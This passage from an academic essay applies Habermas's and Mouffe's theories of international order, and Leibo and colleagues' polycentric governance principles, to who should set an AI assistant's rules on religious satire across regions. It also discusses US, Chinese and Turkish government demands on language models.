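Habermas's distinction between moral and ethical questions implies that humanity as a whole should decide the moral ones and particular communities the ethical ones. His work on international law adds institutions to this division.

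Habermas (2005), in *A Political Constitution for the Pluralist World Society?*, starts from a dilemma that troubled Kant. Kant wanted law to govern relations between states and thought this required a world republic, but he feared that such a republic would become a "soulless despotism", so he proposed a voluntary league of nations as a substitute. Habermas thinks Kant overlooked a third possibility because he assumed that nobody could divide sovereignty and that only a state could have a constitution. In the European Union, member states obey common laws although they control the police and the armies. Habermas proposes three levels:

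- World: a reformed United Nations would keep the peace and protect basic human rights, if necessary against a person's own government. It would have no other powers and would depend on its members for force.
- Between states: continental powers would negotiate binding compromises on matters such as energy, finance and the environment. He thought that only the United States was strong enough to play this part, and hoped that the European Union would become another such power.
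- State: countries would keep their monopoly on force and make their laws democratically.

Habermas argues that the levels need different amounts of democratic support. The world organisation would need only the approval of a critical world public because it would enforce only duties that he considers "rooted in all cultures", such as the duty not to commit crimes against humanity. Negotiations over the world economy decide who gains and loses, so they need much more support, and no institution above the state can yet provide it.

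He rejects two common substitutes. One is to trust independent experts, as many countries do with their central banks, but he thinks that makes sense only for questions that really are technical. The other is to rely on courts. A national court applies laws that an elected legislature made and can change, whereas the World Trade Organization has judges but no legislature. Similarly, an outside board that ruled on an assistant's values might interpret the rulebook fairly, but the people affected would have had no part in writing it.

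In the satire case, a rule against tormenting believers could be valid everywhere without being a matter for the United Nations, because Habermas gives moral norms a wide reach but gives the world organisation few powers to enforce them. The regions would probably settle by compromise whether the satire should be written at all. They would need representatives with a mandate from the people in each region, but at present the developer would be negotiating with governments or merely with itself. In *Does the Constitutionalization of International Law Still Have a Chance?* (2006), Habermas also denies that rules which corporations make for their own dealings count as law unless states or international organisations implement them, so by that standard a developer's rulebook is company policy, however many people it affects.

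In the same essay, Habermas makes an argument about superpowers that applies fairly well to developers. With the United States and the invasion of Iraq in mind, he imagines a powerful country that has the best motives and intelligent policies and decides on everyone's behalf. He objects, much as he did to Kant's solitary test, that the country can't be sure its proposal suits everyone until the others have argued about it. Being a democracy doesn't solve the problem, because its citizens see the question from the same perspective as their government. A developer that consulted thousands of people in region A and nobody in region C would be in the same position.

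### Mouffe's regional poles

Mouffe (2010) objects to letting the world level make the final decision. In *Política agonística en un mundo multipolar*, she argues that a world republic could only mean the rule of a dominant power that had imposed its outlook on everybody else. Because that power would identify its interests with humanity's, it would treat any disagreement as an illegitimate challenge to reason. She proposes a world of several large regional units, each with its own institutions and form of democracy. International bodies would still regulate relations between the regions, but there would be no single centre of authority.

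In *On the Political*, Mouffe (2005) calls for a balance between regional poles, with several dominant powers instead of one. She calls this "a pluralization of hegemonies" in *Agonistics*. She hopes the regions will quarrel as adversaries once none of them has to defend its way of life against a supposedly universal model, though she doesn't expect the quarrels to stop.

On this view, region C should have its own rule on satire, and nobody should expect the three regions to agree on a final one. But three regional settings controlled by one company wouldn't make a multipolar world, since the company could change any of them. Assistants from developers based in different regions would come closer, if people in C had some control over theirs.

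Mouffe's attack on world government applies less to Habermas than one might expect, since he also rejects a world republic and wants strong regional powers. They disagree about whether any body should be able to overrule a region to protect the people in it. Mouffe sets her own limit by asking for recognition of a plurality of *just* forms of society, but she doesn't explain who should judge whether a society is just. If each region judges itself, the word "just" sets no limit. If other regions judge, they need a standard that applies across borders, which is what she accuses universalists of imposing.

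Habermas describes a plan that Carl Schmitt proposed in 1941, as Germany was expanding eastwards. It would have divided the world into "hemispheres", each closed to outside interference and dominated by a leading nation. Habermas calls the plan fascist and warns that an updated version could become attractive again. Mouffe has learned a lot from Schmitt, but she wants democracy within the regions and more equal relations between them. The comparison therefore doesn't refute her, but it does show that a region can be independent while the people who live there have very little freedom. César Eduardo Santos questions both her regional blocs and her alternative forms of democracy because of how each has turned out in practice.

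### Many authorities at once

Leibo and colleagues would spread decisions over several levels at the same time. Leibo and colleagues propose four principles for AI systems that serve people with lasting disagreements:

- Contextual grounding: a system should know about the situation it is in, including the place, people's roles, current events and local customs.
- Community customization: communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets.
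- Continual adaptation: a system should keep learning what people consider appropriate from their approval and disapproval.
- Polycentric governance: users, app developers, platforms and regulators should each have defined responsibilities, with no single authority deciding everything.

The first two principles are meant to make models less bland. If a model can't distinguish a quiet library from a busy casino, its designers have to make it behave as though it were always in the library. Leibo and colleagues, like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, prefer many specialised systems. The company that makes the underlying model would maintain basic safety limits, and other developers would adapt the model, so a comedy-writing tool could take risks that a technical support assistant should avoid.

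Collecting the information needed for contextual grounding could be dangerous. To adjust its jokes to a user in C, an assistant may have to know where she lives and what she believes, and a dissenter has good reason to hide that information. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge the privacy problem and suggest safeguards such as processing data on the user's device. On-device processing would help, but it would not protect someone whose government can search her phone.

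Continual adaptation has a related weakness, because a system can't learn from approval that dissenters in C are afraid to show. Leibo and colleagues want feedback channels that resist manipulation, but such channels wouldn't solve this problem.

Their fourth principle conflicts with the technical arrangement they consider workable. If every assistant in the three regions ran on one company's model, that company's safety limits would apply worldwide, and the supposedly polycentric system would have a single centre. To avoid this, communities would need a choice of underlying models, or people outside the company would need some control over the limits.

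| Level | Habermas | Mouffe | Leibo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Basic liberties | No specific role in her world order | Settings within limits that others set |
| Community | Its own idea of a good life | A side in political conflict | Norms for the systems it uses |
| Country | Democratic lawmaking and force | Contest between parties | Regulation, as one authority among several |
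| Region | Negotiation with other regions | Its own institutions and form of democracy | No special role |
| World | Peace and basic human rights | Some common institutions, no final authority | Basic limits from the makers of underlying models |

### Satire that crosses a border

Suppose one in a thousand of the 520 million supporters shares one sketch a day. A ban in region C would not keep out those 520,000 daily sketches. It also wouldn't reliably stop people in C from writing their own, because they could hide their location and use A's assistant.

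Democratic accountability assumes that the people who make a decision are the same people it affects, and Habermas thinks globalisation has made this assumption absurd. On his principles, C's believers are entitled to a hearing on A's rule. But satirists in A could also ask for a hearing on C's ban, since it cuts them off from readers and collaborators there. If everyone affected joins every discussion, the regions return to a single worldwide discussion, although each side now has to listen to the other.

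Mouffe would let the regions negotiate. This avoids pretending they share a moral view, but the stronger region may get its way, so she also wants their relations to be more equal.

Leibo and colleagues treat such conflicts as normal. Their examples include a baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, environmental groups that lobby for laws binding on everyone, and social media companies that enforce one set of rules on billions of people. They think groups can legitimately press their norms on outsiders and that societies need ways to manage the resulting disputes. Their view gives C's believers a right to campaign against A's satire and A's satirists a right to campaign against C's ban, but it provides no test for who should win.

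A developer could narrow the dispute by treating writing, sending and receiving satire separately. Users could decide what the assistant writes for them. All assistants could refuse to help anyone use satire to torment a particular believer. The believer could have her own assistant filter what she sees. She would still object that the satire exists, but no rule for an assistant could fully meet that objection, because people can mock prophets without one.

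Leaving so much to private settings is open to Habermas's criticism of the idea of a world run as a market, in which people keep their individual liberties but lose any say over the society those liberties together produce. Millions of separate filters would spare believers some distress, but they would not give believers and satirists any occasion to decide together how public life should treat religion.

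### Who speaks for region C

If each region sets its own rule, C overrules only 20 million people, compared with the 240 million in B. Those 20 million may still have the strongest complaint, because many of them may have no other safe way to mock the clergy.

Habermas's world order recognises these people as individuals with rights against their own state. In practice it would do little for them, since he limits the world organisation to preventing war and the gravest abuses, and a chatbot's refusal to write a joke falls into neither category. Under Mouffe's account of democracy, C's dissenters are adversaries with a right to campaign, but under her account of the world, outsiders should respect C's institutions. If those institutions forbid the campaign, she has to give up one of these demands. She could say that C would then not be a just society, but somebody would have to make that judgement.

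A developer could let C set the default but let adults change it for private use. Dissenters could then keep the assistant they want, and believers would have theirs without changing any settings. C's government might well forbid this.

That government may tell the developer that its people reject the satire. Nine in ten of them do, but the government might say the same if only four in ten did. Habermas notes that international treaties can get their legitimacy, at best, from how democratic the states that sign them are. A government that nobody can vote out can therefore give the developer permission to operate, and perhaps useful information, but not the consent of its people. Elected governments have a better claim to speak for their people, but he warns that when their delegates make agreements in distant organisations, the most powerful members dominate and voters at home hardly discuss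 the matter.

Under polycentric governance, the developer could consult religious organisations, writers, exiles and anonymous users as well as the government. This is a sensible way to find out what people in C think, but it doesn't give them all equal power, because only the government can ban the assistant or arrest the developer's staff.

### Who draws the borders

Splitting B reduced the number of people overruled from 320 million to 170 million, but this reduction depended more on where the borders ran than on the number of regions. A developer could get the same result with only two regions by joining northern B to A and southern B to C. The first region would have 450 million supporters and 100 million opponents, and the second would have 70 million supporters and 380 million opponents, so the two rules would again overrule 170 million people.

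Someone who wanted a particular result could try to get it by choosing the level at which votes are counted. Suppose the developer divides B into three provinces and gives each one vote on B's rule. One province has 200 million people, 90% of whom favour permission. The other two have 150 million people each, about 27% of whom favour it. Permission then loses by two votes to one, although 52% of people in B want it.

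Habermas mostly starts from existing states, whose citizens are at least used to making laws together. Mouffe has less justification for taking regions for granted, because she has argued that power shapes political groups, and a "regional pole" is surely one. Leibo and colleagues expect communities to overlap. For example, a Catholic comedian in southern B who works for a company from A belongs to at least four, and somebody has to decide which community's norms apply when he opens the assistant at work.

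Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, object to treating "Western societies" or "Global South users" as units with stable preferences. They note that a well-paid technology worker and a content moderator in insecure work may have very different experiences of AI even in the same country. They would give more weight to the people most exposed to a system's harms, wherever those people live. This is a useful correction to grouping people by region, and it would let believers who depend on the assistant form one constituency across all three regions. But their short paper doesn't explain how to measure exposure, and in the satire case the believer and the dissenter would each claim to be more exposed.

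Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, is more concerned with who has authority over the categories a system uses. His example is a project on images of public spaces, in which participants came up with 634 ideas about what makes such a space good. Workshops reduced these to six criteria, including safety and comfort. People then compared pairs of images, and the researchers turned the comparisons into training targets by majority vote, although participants often favoured neither image. So moving a decision down to the community doesn't by itself prevent the procedure from oversimplifying what people said.

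Mushkani accepts that AI systems have to simplify, but he asks developers to limit what each category is used for, document the reasons for it, preserve known dissent and let people appeal. For borders, this would mean publishing the reasons for treating B as one region and letting people in the south ask to become a separate region. The developer would also need a rule for when to stop dividing regions, since cities in the south that favour satire could then ask to separate from southern B, and so on down to the individual.

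### What governments now demand of models

Governments have begun to make some of these decisions. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", is that a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology to avoid, and criticises an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

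The order applies only to models the government buys. Vendors can meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's specifications or its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to include the principles in their contracts and to make sure users have a way to report answers that break them. None of this would obviously stop a federal employee's assistant from writing the satire, because the employee would have asked for it.

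China's rules reach much further. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

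Chinese officials turned these values into tests in a 2024 technical standard. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought not to answer, but no more than 5% of another set on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. A developer therefore can't comply by making its model avoid politics, because the model has to discuss the political system in an acceptable way.

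Other governments intervene case by case. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked access to some output from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, after it insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

Habermas could find some legitimacy in the American order. An elected president issued it, courts can review it, and voters can choose a successor who will repeal it. It also covers the government's own purchases, which a government should have some control over. But he would want to know whether people who disagreed about neutrality had argued over the definition, since a president's confidence that his view is impartial is no better evidence that it is than a superpower's confidence in its own view. The order could also affect people who never voted for the president. If a developer finds it cheaper to train one model than two, terms written for American officials may shape what the assistant says in region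 C.

Mouffe would be more suspicious of the word "neutrality", because an order that names one side's ideas as dogma is part of a political struggle, and calling the result neutral makes it harder to oppose. She might prefer the disclosure provision, because a developer that publishes its judgements at least admits to having made some. She would also count it in the order's favour that opponents can campaign against it openly.

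Habermas and Mouffe would both find the Chinese rules harder to defend, though not because the values are socialist. Habermas wants non-Western societies to be able to modernise from their own cultural resources, but he would object that people can't show whether they accept these values if publicly rejecting them is dangerous. Mouffe would oppose any attempt to impose Western liberal values on China, and her multipolar world gives outsiders a reason to leave China's rules alone. It doesn't give Chinese dissenters a reason to accept them, though. Her theory requires that opponents of the ruling view have a right to fight for another one, and they have little room to do so when the rules make a model repeat the ruling view and suppress calls to replace it.

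A developer that wants to operate under several governments may have to obey rules it considers illegitimate, or withdraw. The dissenter in C would lose the assistant if the developer withdrew, but if it obeyed, she might get an assistant that praises her government. OpenAI's rule is that a localized model should tell users what type of information it has omitted to comply with the law. This would help her a little, as long as the government allows the notice.
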